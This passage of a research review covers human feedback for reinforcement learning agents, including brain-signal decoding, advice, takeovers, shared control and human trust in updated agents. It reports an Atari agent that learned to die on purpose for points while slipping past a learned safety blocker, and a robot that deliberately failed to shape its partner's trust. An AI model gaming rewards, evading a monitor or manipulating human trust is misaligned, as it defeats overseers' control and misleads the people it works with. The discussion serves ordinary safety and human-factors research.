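fNIRS uses a headband instead of an electrode cap and tolerates movement better than EEG. Researchers mostly use it to measure mental workload. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also shows how well an agent is doing. They recorded 25 people during three tasks: Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird and a robot arm that has to put a cube in a marked place. Each task had a passive condition, in which participants watched an agent, and an active one, in which they controlled it with a keyboard or game controller. Each person completed three or four of the six combinations, spending two to five minutes on each.

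No agent learned during the sessions. In the passive condition, participants watched a policy that the researchers had trained beforehand and then deliberately made fail. The policy acted well at the start of each episode, but at some point the program could switch it to bad behaviour for the rest of the episode. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the project, gives the probability of this switch as about 0.3.

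In Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird, the program did this by adding the best action's probability to that of a bad one. If the policy would choose its four actions with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the program could change these to 0, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.73. The lander then missed the landing area or crashed, and the bird hit a pipe early. To make the robot arm fail moderately, the program gave it the wrong goal, so it moved smoothly to the wrong place. For a severe failure, the program added random jolts to the joints, which could make the arm drop or throw the cube.

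The researchers labelled everything before the switch as good and everything after it as moderately bad or very bad. They also scored each action more finely by comparing it with the choices of ten near-optimal policies. For the robot arm, the error was the average distance between its movement and the ten policies' movements. For the two games, they used a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single chosen action, this comes down to

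E = −(1/10) · Σ ln π_k(a)

where π_k(a) is the probability that policy k would choose the action. If nine policies give it a probability of 0.8 and one gives it 0.1, the error is about 0.43. The researchers used ten policies because there is often more than one good way to act. But averaging only partly solves this. If five policies pass an obstacle on the left and five on the right, with probabilities of 0.95 for their own side and 0.01 for the other, either choice gets an error of 2.33, though both are good.

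The decoders received windows of 5 to 7 seconds of the signal, each summarized in 48 numbers such as its average and slope. Santaniello and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how many bad moments the decoder finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Guessing gives about 0.50 with two categories (good or bad) and 0.33 with three. The table shows scores for people whose data the decoder had partly seen in training, for entirely new people, and for new people after fine-tuning, meaning further training on about 20% of their own data:

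| Condition | Two categories: known / new / fine-tuned | Three categories: known / new / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, watching | 0.72 / 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.33 / 0.41 |
| Robot arm, playing | 0.67 / 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.29 / 0.35 |
| Lunar Lander, watching | 0.61 / 0.45 / 0.56 | 0.46 / 0.26 / 0.36 |
| Lunar Lander, playing | 0.62 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.27 / 0.42 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 / 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.35 / 0.26 / 0.39 |
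| Flappy Bird, playing | 0.66 / 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.31 / 0.51 |

Decoders trained and tested on a single person scored even higher, at 0.79 for two categories and 0.75 for three. Decoders that predicted the size of the error explained 77% of the variation in error size when known people watched and 81% when they played.

Without fine-tuning, the decoders did no better than chance on new people. The six scores for two categories average 0.49, slightly below chance. Santaniello and colleagues write that fine-tuning improved these scores by 17%, but the averages in the table rise from 0.49 to 0.55, which is about 13%. For three categories, their figure of 41% matches the table. These percentages overstate the gain because they are measured from scores at or below chance. The decoders also failed to predict the size of the error for new people. Fine-tuning helped noticeably in only one condition,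 playing Lunar Lander, where the share of variation explained rose from 1% to 23%.

### What the decoders may have picked up

One possible explanation for the large gap between known and new people is that people's brains respond differently. *The Tufts fNIRS Mental Workload Dataset & Benchmark for Brain-Computer Interfaces* also reports that fNIRS signals vary a lot between people, and that this makes it hard to build models for new users.

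The other is that the tests on known people were too easy. A new window began every 1 to 2 seconds, so neighbouring windows overlapped. Two 6-second windows that start a second apart share five sixths of their data and usually have the same label. Santaniello and colleagues put 60% of the windows in the training set, but don't report keeping overlapping windows out of the test set. If they assigned windows at random, about 84% of the test windows (1 − 0.4²) would have had a direct neighbour in the training set, before they dropped some windows to balance the categories. A decoder could then score well by matching test windows to overlapping training windows, without learning what a response to failure looks like. The fine-tuned scores could have the same problem. Splitting the data by episode would show whether the overlap raised the scores.

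The delay in blood flow gives another reason to suspect this. Each window got the label of its last moment, but the response to that moment comes 5 to 7 seconds later. According to the researchers' earlier account, failure usually began only a few seconds before the episode was lost. Much of the brain's response to a crash may therefore have arrived during the next episode, when the agent was doing well again and the label was "good".

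Even a decoder that passed a stricter test might not be detecting a judgement. The severe robot failures were sudden jolts, and people may react to a jolt whether or not they think it was a mistake. In the active condition, the labels describe the participant's own playing. Someone who is losing control of the lander probably tries harder and moves more, and either could affect the signal. Decoder scores were similar on average for watching and playing, but the decoders may have detected different things in the two conditions.

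### Training a robot on old recordings

Santaniello and colleagues (2025) did not train any agents on the signals. A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used the recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm to pick up and place a cube. The arm practised by itself and also learned from the recorded actions, each paired with the decoder's output.

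The researchers tried three ways of using the decoder's output. Adding it to the action values helped most. If an action's value was 1, the average for good actions was 2, and the decoder was 70% confident that this action was good, the value became 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.4. Using the output to choose which experiences the arm trained on more often helped a little, and adding it to the reward made almost no difference. The recordings helped only early in training, until the arm succeeded in about 20% of attempts.

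The arm learned faster from the passive recordings than from the active ones, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the brain signals. About half of the actions in the passive recordings came from a near-optimal policy, while the participants who played were beginners and sometimes never got the cube to its goal.

To check that the benefit came from the brain signals, Santaniello and colleagues randomly changed some of the decoder's outputs, and the benefit shrank. This shows that the outputs contained useful information, but not that the information came from the brain. The researchers had trained the decoders on data from all the available participants, with labels based on near-optimal behaviour. If a decoder had partly memorized which recorded moments were good, its outputs would still have helped the arm, and randomly changing them would have reduced that benefit too. A better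 check would be to train the decoders on brain recordings shuffled between moments and see whether the benefit disappears. The researchers also point out that the labels reflect how good the action was and may not match what the participant thought of it.

### Is watching easier than pressing a key?

Part of the case for implicit feedback is that it spares people effort. In the 2025 experiment, participants rated playing as more demanding than watching in nearly every category of the NASA-TLX, and playing Lunar Lander as especially demanding. Everyone watched before they played, so tiredness may have added to the difference. These ratings don't show how much effort a button adds, because a trainer who marks actions as good or bad is also watching. Measuring that would require comparing watching with a key to press and watching without one, and the experiment had no such condition.

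Online workers who marked moves with key presses in Xu and colleagues' maze rated their comfort at 5.4 out of 7 when the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and at 3.9 when it moved every half second. These ratings suggest that pressing keys is fairly comfortable at the slower speed, which Xu and colleagues also used for EEG, and becomes a burden mainly when the agent is fast. They report no comfort ratings for the electrode cap.

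Watching can also be too easy to hold an observer's attention. Santaniello and colleagues' participants described watching Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird as "boring". In one experiment that Achanccaray and colleagues review, error-related potentials got weaker in the second half of a long maze task, when some participants were bored. In another, they got weaker when participants did mental arithmetic at the same time. When a bored trainer stops pressing a key, a TAMER agent stops changing its estimates, but a decoder keeps producing a judgement for every action even after the person has stopped paying attention.

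## What changes when the observer can give advice or take the controls?

Someone watching the agent head for a hole in the frozen lake often knows what it should do instead, but can't express this with a frown or a "bad" key. Some researchers therefore let people name a better action, block the agent's action or take over the controls.

### What an intervention tells the agent

On the frozen lake, advice names one of the four moves, whereas "bad" only rules one out. If each move is equally likely to be the one the person wants, naming it provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, while correctly marking a randomly chosen move "good" or "bad" provides 0.81 bits on average. With only two possible moves, advice loses this advantage because "bad" also identifies the right move.

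Blocking happens before the move, so the figure never falls. The agent learns that the move was unacceptable, much as it would from "bad", but doesn't experience what would have followed. If the person takes over for several moves, the agent gets a series of recommended actions and reaches states it might not have found by itself. The timing is informative too, because it shows when the person thought help was needed. (A program can also use a correction to select a different policy trained beforehand.)

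A person who lets the agent continue may think its behaviour is good enough, or may be slow, distracted or waiting to see whether the agent recovers. As with a trainer's silence, the agent can interpret the lack of intervention only if it has information about how readily the person would have stepped in.

### Advice and marks in Mountain Car

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluative feedback with informative advice. Ten students marked a car's last action as good or bad, and ten others told it to accelerate left or right. The researchers had explained to both groups that the best strategy is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving.

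The car learned live by Q-learning, and participants had 500 milliseconds to respond at each step. A mark raised or lowered the environment reward by 1, whereas the car carried out advice immediately. Participants stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

| Measure | Advice group, compared with marking group | p |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a response | more than twice as many | 0.037 |
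| Share of steps with a response | almost twice as high | 0.110 |
| Share of responses that were correct | almost twice as high | < 0.001 |
| Rating of how well the car followed them | higher | 0.115 |
| Rating of own understanding, before training | lower | 0.054 |
| Rating of own understanding, after training | about the same | 0.698 |

Bignold and colleagues counted p-values up to 0.1146 as significant because the groups were small. The comparison of how well the car followed its teachers had exactly that p-value, so the threshold looks fitted to the results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the groups differ only in the number of responses and their accuracy. The advisers were also more confident that their responses were correct, and most people in both groups were content with how much they had interacted with the car.

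The difference in accuracy is too large to be chance, but better judgement can't explain all of it. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, "almost twice" means that the marks were at best right little more than half the time, about as often as random key presses would be, even though the students knew the solution. Bignold and colleagues suggest that many responses arrived one step late. Late advice is usually still correct, because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next. But a late mark is applied to the car's next action, which an untrained car chooses more or less at random. The advisers' mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the right direction changes, while the markers' mistakes had no obvious pattern.

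Unlike TAMER, the program did not allow for reaction time, so the result is better evidence against uncorrected marks at this speed than against marks in general. The volunteers who trained Loftin and colleagues' slower virtual dog made far fewer errors. A preference for praise may also have lowered accuracy, since 66% of the marks were positive on average. If a third of a car's actions are right and someone praises two thirds of all its actions at random, only 44% of the marks will be correct.

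Advice also had a more visible effect than criticism. The car used a step size of 0.25 and lost 1 point per step. If the values in its table start at zero, an action's value drops to −0.25 after one try, or to −0.5 if the participant criticizes it. Both are below the values of the untried actions, so the car will usually try something else next time either way, and the participant can't see any effect from the first criticism.

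*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the results of this trial to set realistic accuracy and response rates for simulated advisers. If late key presses caused most of the errors in the trial, they also lowered the accuracy set for the simulated advisers.

### Giving feedback while controlling

A person at the controls could also give feedback on the agent's actions, but people already find playing more demanding than watching. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017), 13 people trained a simulated humanoid robot in three conditions: control only, feedback only, and both at once. The robot's right arm bent and straightened in a fixed pattern, and the agent had to learn to match it with the left elbow. Participants flexed their wrist whenever the right arm bent, and an armband recorded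 their muscle activity. The agent received this muscle signal as an input and had to learn how to respond to it, so the participants' "control" did not move the robot directly. In the feedback-only condition, a simulated signal replaced the muscle signal.

Participants tended to give less feedback when they also had to control the robot, but the difference was not significant. Their muscle signals became more variable, but the errors in them did not increase significantly. Mathewson and Pilarski conclude that people can add feedback without sacrificing the quality of their control. With 13 participants, the results are also compatible with a modest loss of quality. Several participants said that concentrating on both tasks was difficult.

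Participants gave noticeably less feedback when the right arm changed position and they had to adjust their wrist. The left elbow also had to move at these moments, so the agent got the least feedback when it had to change what it was doing. This did not visibly harm learning, but the task was too easy to show whether less feedback could do so. The agent also received the environment reward at every step and learned about equally well in all three conditions.

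### Feedback or a demonstration

In a demonstration, the person controls the agent for the whole episode. Knox, Taylor and Stone compared this with TAMER in a pilot study, described in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*. Sixteen students taught agents to balance a pole on a cart and then to drive in Mountain Car, using both methods in each task. With TAMER, the agent acted and learned from live feedback. With demonstrations, it learned to imitate the student's moves, but the student did not see what the agent had learned.

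Demonstrations led to better policies in both tasks, but the order in which students used the methods also seemed to matter. When Knox and colleagues compared only the results from the method each student used second, the two methods performed almost equally well. They suspect that people need more preparation to teach by feedback, because using the controls is like playing a video game, while marking actions is unfamiliar. In an earlier experiment, they prepared TAMER trainers more thoroughly and announced high scores to spur competition, and those trainers' agents came closer to the demonstrators' performance.

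The evidence on the order of feedback and demonstrations is limited. The computer assigned the order by simulated coin toss, and only two of the 16 students in the pole task and four of the 13 in Mountain Car gave feedback second. The researchers also changed the instructions after 11 students, telling the rest to give feedback often. Both feedback and demonstrations worked better after this, although the new instruction concerned only feedback, so the later students may have been better teachers. Knox and colleagues did no significance tests.

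The pilot also shows a disadvantage of demonstrations. In Mountain Car, the imitating agent consistently drove worse than the student had just driven. A student who demonstrates a good run cannot notice this, whereas a TAMER trainer sees the agent's mistakes and can respond.

### Blocking disastrous actions

Feedback given after an action comes too late if the action must never happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train agents in three Atari games without any disasters. They counted it as a disaster if the paddle went near the bottom of the screen in Pong, if the agent shot its own barriers in Space Invaders, or if it lost a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person could prevent most of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

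Two of the researchers slowed the game down, watched every frame for about 4.5 hours and blocked dangerous actions. Each time they blocked an action, the program carried out a safe one instead and the agent received a penalty. A neural network trained on the researchers' decisions then took over the blocking, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the blocking network had failed there because the agent can score more by dying on the first level. It then repeats part of that level, where points are easier to get than on the second. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it,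 which the network did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the network's training labels, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

Agents that were heavily penalized for disasters but not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was apparently because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a disastrous action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent whose disastrous actions are blocked may therefore look safe without having learned to avoid them, so the blocking has to continue.

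Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time a person takes per observation, N is the number of disastrous actions the network needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseer had started with such an agent, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without breaks. So the better an agent already is at avoiding a mistake, the longer it takes to collect examples of that mistake. The estimate assumes that the person watches everything, and Saunders and colleagues suggest calling on them only in unfamiliar or dangerous states.

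### Sharing the controls in Lunar Lander

A person and an agent can also share control throughout an episode. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), a person steered a lunar lander with the help of a "copilot", an agent that could change the person's commands. Only the person could see the landing site, so the copilot had to infer its location from the person's key presses.

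If the copilot always took the action it rated highest, people would no longer see the effects of their own commands and could not correct them. The copilot therefore carries out the command if it is good enough, and otherwise the most similar action that is. An action a is good enough if

Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − τ) · (Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest action values in that state, and τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Suppose the available actions have values of −20, 0 and 10. With τ = 0.6, an action has to be at least 12 points above the lowest value. The copilot would accept a command worth 0, which is 20 points above it, but would replace one worth −20. With τ = 0 it accepts only the best action, and with τ = 1 it accepts everything. The researchers used 0.6 while the person was pressing a key and 0 otherwise.

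Twelve people practised for 20 episodes, then flew 30 alone and 30 with the copilot, with the order balanced across participants. All 12 landed at the right place more often and crashed less often with the copilot. As expected, the teams also landed successfully more often than the copilot alone, because the copilot didn't know where to land. But they crashed more often than it did, because in the teams it accepted imperfect commands. The comparison with people flying alone is more useful, because they had all the information they needed and still did worse than the teams.

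Every participant flew with a copilot that had trained first alone and then on that participant's flying, so the experiment does not show whether the second stage was necessary. In simulations with a slow-reacting pilot, a copilot trained alone was about as helpful as one trained with that pilot (29% and 31% successful landings).

Participants found the copilot helpful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) compared a different copilot with a placebo that did nothing, without telling participants which was which. In Lunar Lander, every participant preferred the real copilot. They also rated it as more consistent, although the placebo's behaviour never varied. They may have been rating how steadily the craft flew rather than how consistently the copilot behaved.

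### When do people step in?

To learn from the moments when a person leaves the agent alone, a program needs a model of when people intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, assume that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

P(intervene) = Φ(Q_person − Q_expected − c)

Q_person is the value of the action the person would take. Q_expected is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when the result is zero.

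Suppose the robot's behaviour in some situation is either as good as the person's or worse by 2, with equal probability, and the person knows which. If c = 1, the person intervenes with probability Φ(−1) = 16% when the behaviour is as good and Φ(1) = 84% when it is worse. If they do nothing, the probability that the robot is behaving well rises from 50% to 84%. If intervening is harder, with c = 3, it rises only to 54%, because the person would probably have done nothing in either case.

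These values and the person's expectations are unknown to the robot, so MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for the person's expectations. It trains them to fit both the person's interventions and the moments when the person did not intervene.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the rule with ten people who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Participants first saw three attempts by a mediocre policy. They could then take over whenever they liked, and the program retrained the policy on the recordings. They intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, so a program that always predicted "no intervention" would have been right 60% to 70% of the time. MILE predicted interventions better than both that baseline and an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. The paper also reports good results in Lunar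 Lander, but with simulated people who followed MILE's own rule, so those results don't show that real people follow it.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the rule considers only the current state, whereas people may watch for a while before they act. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, and were in control for about 40,000 of 200,000 steps. The researchers used a separately trained agent to estimate how good each action and state was. The robot's actions were about equally good whether or not the person intervened, but interventions tended to follow periods in which the robot's state had stopped improving or had got worse.

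This does not quite refute MILE, because its rule depends on the action a person expects, not the one the robot takes. Someone who has watched the robot get stuck will probably expect it to stay stuck. Comparing single actions may also be too insensitive. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, one wasted step lowers the value of a state by only 1%, while the loss from 50 wasted steps is easy to detect. People might object to every wasted step but intervene only after enough of them.

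Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people's corrections were worse than the trained agent's actions in the same states. Some of the difference may reflect a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side. Their learning method therefore adds a reward bonus for actions taken during a takeover, rather than only copying corrections. The bonus doesn't count towards the value of earlier steps, because otherwise the agent could learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued.

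Takeovers in driving are also hard to interpret. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) assumes that human corrections come late and generates training examples in which the same correction starts earlier, in half-second steps. Drivers may also take over when the car has made no mistake. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier study of everyday driving in which most takeovers were voluntary adjustments to suit the driver. Drivers who made more of them were less satisfied.

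People could intervene earlier if they knew what the agent was about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) showed the supervisor of a simulated car the car's predicted path for the next second, marked with red dots if it led to a collision. When the supervisor took over, the program also treated their action as better than the car's in the next four predicted states. After 12 minutes of training, the car completed 76% of test drives by itself, compared with 46% for the best alternative method. The supervisor was in control for 29% of the training steps, compared with 32% to 69% for other methods that used human takeovers.

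When Cai and colleagues used a simulated supervisor, removing the assumption about future states cut the success rate from 81% to 42%, so the learning method itself helps. The experiment can't show how much the display helps a human supervisor, because the supervisor was simulated.

### An intervention also changes what the person sees

Advice, blocking and takeovers affect what the agent learns, but they also change its next state, so they change what the person has to judge next. A mark has little effect on the current episode. When people teach better by advice than by marks, this may be because they are better at giving advice, or because the advice led the agent into situations that are easier to judge.

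The Mountain Car experiment shows signs of this. Cars that received advice reached higher speeds and visited more states than cars that received marks. Participants in both groups responded most often in the extreme states that a car reaches only once it drives well. Bignold and colleagues think both marking and advising are easier in those states. So the advisers' earlier advice could explain part of their higher accuracy and response rate. Similarly, a copilot in Lunar Lander makes the craft steadier, and the person may give better commands for that reason alone.

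Testing the agent without the person, as Knox and colleagues did for 1,000 episodes after every teaching episode, shows how much the agent has learned but not why one group taught better. To find out why, researchers could record the cars that received advice and ask new participants to mark their actions at the same speed. If these marks were much more accurate than those in the original experiment, easier situations would explain part of the advisers' advantage. If they were just as inaccurate, the difference would have to come from the response itself, including how much a delay reduces its usefulness.

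## Can people tell whether their feedback helped, and do they trust the right agent?

A person who has corrected an agent has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one, and eventually whether to let it act alone. Corrections sometimes make an agent worse, and someone who doesn't notice may hand over a task they would have done better themselves.

### Ratings, delegation and calibration

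Researchers use "trust" to mean people's ratings of an agent, their decisions to delegate to it, or calibrated trust, in which reliance matches the agent's performance. People can rate an agent highly and often delegate to it even when its performance doesn't justify either.

Suppose people average 8 points per round in a game, while agent A averages 9 and agent B averages 5. Each agent is available for one round, which a person can delegate or play:

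| Ratings of A and B | Delegates to | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | both | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| 2 and 2 | neither | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| 5 and 3 | A only | 9 + 8 = 17 |

The person who trusts the agents most earns the least, and even blanket distrust does better.

Trust in this sense also depends on how good people think they are at the task. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic view that people tend to delegate when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. Someone who averages 4 points but believes they average 8 will refuse agent B's help, even if they know exactly how well agent B performs.

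*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that maximizing trust alone does not always lead to the best team performance. The robot in the study had a model of its partner's trust and planned its actions to maximize team performance. It sometimes failed on purpose in order to influence that trust.

### Updates that help and updates that harm

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can tell if their corrections improved an agent. They recruited 308 people online and analysed data from 280, excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. The agent moved through a gridworld with coloured balls and lava, and had up to 70 steps to reach a goal. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants learned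 these values, took a short quiz and played three practice episodes.

In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play one board. They then went through its moves and named a better action wherever they disagreed. The agent did not learn from these corrections. The researchers had trained six policies beforehand, each for different point values, so that some avoided lava more strongly than others or preferred different balls. After each round, the program considered policies close to the current one and picked the one with the highest agreement:

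Agree(π) = Σ 1[π(s) = a_p]

This counts the participant's corrections so far that match the policy, meaning that the policy's preferred action in state s is the action a_p the participant named there.

An update chosen this way can make the agent worse because the formula leaves out every move that the participant was happy with. Suppose the agent picks up a blue ball for 4 points and then crosses one lava tile, which loses 3, for a total of 1 point before step costs. The participant corrects only the step onto the lava. A policy that avoids lava but ignores blue balls matches this correction perfectly and earns 0.

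The researchers told participants that updates could make the agent better or worse, and divided them into four groups:

- The control group (69 people) only read that the agent had changed, and the new policy took over automatically.
- The same-board group (62) saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- The random-board group (76) saw them on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
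- The contrast group (73) saw them on a board where their scores differed most.

Everyone outside the control group then chose which policy to keep. The main measure was whether the chosen policy scored higher on average across the 18 boards. Solomon and colleagues also checked which policy was better on the board the participant had corrected.

In the control group, updates improved the agent's score on the corrected board in 74% of comparisons, and its average score across boards in 65%. Someone who accepted every update without looking would therefore be right in about two thirds of comparisons.

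The contrast group chose the better policy across boards significantly more often than each of the other groups (p = 0.003 or lower). The same-board group did best at judging the corrected board, although its lead over the control group there was only marginal (p = 0.088). The two displays had different strengths:

| Measure | Same board | Most contrasting board | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices across boards, when the update did harm | 42.0% | 72.7% | 0.0002 |
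| Correct choices for the corrected board, when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% | 0.004 |
| Agent's skill compared with one's own (1–7, 4 = equal) | 3.13 | 3.64 | 0.026, one-sided |
| Overall satisfaction with the display (mean rating) | 4.98 | 4.90 | not significant |
| "Helped me see how my feedback changed the agent's behavior" | 5.06 | 4.55 | 0.042 |

When an update did harm, people who saw the same board again accepted it 58% of the time. The percentages and the test statistic match 29 of 69 harmful updates correctly rejected in this group and 56 of 77 in the contrast group. Each person judged only about one harmful update, but the difference between the groups is large. For the overall comparison, the test statistic is too large for a test with one score per person, so the researchers must have counted each choice separately, which makes the p-value overstate the strength of the evidence.

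Participants were about equally satisfied with all three displays. They found the same-board display most helpful for seeing the effect of their feedback, which makes sense because it shows exactly what changed where they had intervened, but it doesn't show whether the agent got worse elsewhere.

### The limits of the contrasting board

The program needs the true score to find the most contrasting board. Solomon and colleagues could calculate it because they had set the point values. But people often give feedback because nobody has written down what they want. Amitai and Amir's method shows states in which two agents would act differently. It doesn't need a true score, but without one it may show differences that the person doesn't care about.

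Even with the true score, the most contrasting board can be misleading. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 points on an 18th. The average improves by 12/18, or about 0.67 points, but a participant who sees only the board with the largest difference will see the loss and reasonably reject a good update.

The comparison with the control group has a different problem, because those participants could not reject updates. Their results show what happens when every update goes through, not how well people judge without a demonstration. A better control group would have read the same notice and then decided whether to accept the update.

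This also affects the final agents' scores. The contrast group's agents averaged 9.77 points across boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 for the control group (p < 0.0001). The random-board group therefore achieved more than half of the contrast group's gain over the control group. Being able to reject an update after seeing any demonstration may matter about as much as seeing the best one.

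After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next round, with a bonus that depended on the score. The contrast group delegated to the agent most often, but only the difference from the random-board group was significant (p = 0.02). The differences from the same-board group (p = 0.068) and the control group (p = 0.078) were marginal, even with one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance. The contrast group also had better agents than the random-board and control groups, which could explain why it delegated more often than they did.

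Within the contrast group, people who delegated had better agents than people who didn't (p = 0.006), which is stronger evidence of calibration. Solomon and colleagues found no such gap in the other groups. But delegating was the right decision only if the agent played better than the participant would have, and the paper doesn't compare their scores. On average, participants rated the agent as less skilled than themselves, and the researchers had designed the task so that people could easily spot the agent's mistakes. If participants were better players, those who delegated gave up part of their bonus.

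Participants made this choice only once, after the last round, so the experiment can't show whether a harmful update lowered their trust or how long any such effect lasted.

### Do people assume that feedback helps?

Solomon and colleagues explain the mistakes partly by people's tendency to assume that an update is an improvement. They cite earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Their own experiment is less clear, because the agent sometimes did improve on the board that the user had corrected. In the control group, 74% of updates helped on the corrected board but only 65% helped across boards. At least 9% of updates, or about a quarter of the 35% that didn't help overall, must therefore have helped on the corrected board. Even a perfect judge who saw only that board would have accepted them.

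If the same-board group had a similar mix of updates, this explains some of its wrong choices but probably not all of them. Accepting an update when in doubt is also reasonable if most updates help. An experimenter could isolate the assumption by hiding which of the two policies is new. If people then accepted fewer harmful updates, the label "updated" must have influenced them.

According to *Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users*, people also tended to prefer a robot that learned and to rate its capabilities higher, even when it performed worse. Those ratings were miscalibrated if people were judging what the robot could do at that moment, but more defensible if they were considering what it might learn to do later.

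People can also believe their teaching had an effect when it had none. The participants who trained Ho and colleagues' scripted dog believed that it was responding to them. The dog did improve, so they were wrong only about the cause. Solomon and colleagues' participants had the harder task of noticing when the result itself was bad.

### Early impressions and later mistakes

A rating or choice at the end can't show how trust developed. *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents* (Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues, 2021) followed one person's behaviour while an agent was learning. The participant stood in a warm spot in a virtual landscape to fill a heat gauge. Filling it took about 27 seconds and earned a point. Roughly every 20 seconds, a cold wind blew for 4 seconds. Even a fifth of a second in the wind could empty the gauge, so the participant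 had to step away in time.

The agent learned to predict the wind and warned the participant by making a hand controller vibrate. It learned from scratch during each five-minute trial, from the wind rather than from the participant. One version of the agent divided the time since the last gust into equal half-second slots, and the other used slots that got longer as time passed. With regular gusts, the version with lengthening slots gave useful warnings after the second gust. The version with equal slots took until about the sixth or seventh, although its predictions eventually became more accurate.

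With the fast learner, the participant nearly always waited for the warning before stepping away. With the slow learner, he often left before the warning, and when the gusts were regular he relied entirely on his own timing. In his notes, he linked trust to early success and to having to concentrate less, writing, "With trust in my agent, I can let [my] mind wander". Brenneis and colleagues suggest that trust may depend mainly on early encounters, and that fast learning may matter more to trust than accuracy does.

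This was a pilot study, and the researchers say it supports no firm conclusions. The only participant was a member of the team who knew how both agents worked, though not which one he had in a given trial. The study did not measure trust directly. By the time the slow learner became reliable, the participant may have known the rhythm of regular gusts well enough not to need its warnings. After a warning, he sometimes stayed to finish filling the gauge, and 13 of the 14 times he scored this way were with the fast learner. That may be a sign of trust, but the fast learner also warned him earlier than necessary, which gave him more time to take the risk.

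Later mistakes can matter too. In *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, a University of Waterloo thesis, 173 people first rated the seriousness of various errors a robot could make while preparing food. Another 139 then had the experience of teaching trainee robots. Their opinions of the robots improved as the robots got better. Large errors damaged trust more than small ones, but even a small error could significantly damage it. That loss of trust may be an overreaction if the error was a random slip, but not if the robot never learned that part of the task.

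A drop in trust is easier to justify when a robot loses abilities it once had. In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues had 60 people each teach a robot to recognize objects over five sessions, with the robot using one of three learning methods. When the robot forgot objects from earlier sessions, people's trust in it and their ratings of its competence fell significantly over the sessions, while their reported workload stayed the same. Trust fell along with performance, though that doesn't show that it fell by the right amount.

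Trust may in turn affect how people teach. *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) reports that people choose between instructing a robot and evaluating its actions based on its recent performance, its overall progress and their growing trust in it. If so, misplaced trust could also change which kind of teaching the robot receives.

### Do teachers trust an agent more than observers do?

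Someone who teaches an agent sees its mistakes up close, but may also feel responsible for its progress. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned people to teach or supervise a virtual robot that was learning to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. The experimenters controlled the robot's progress so that it went from making many mistakes to being nearly flawless over 15 trials.

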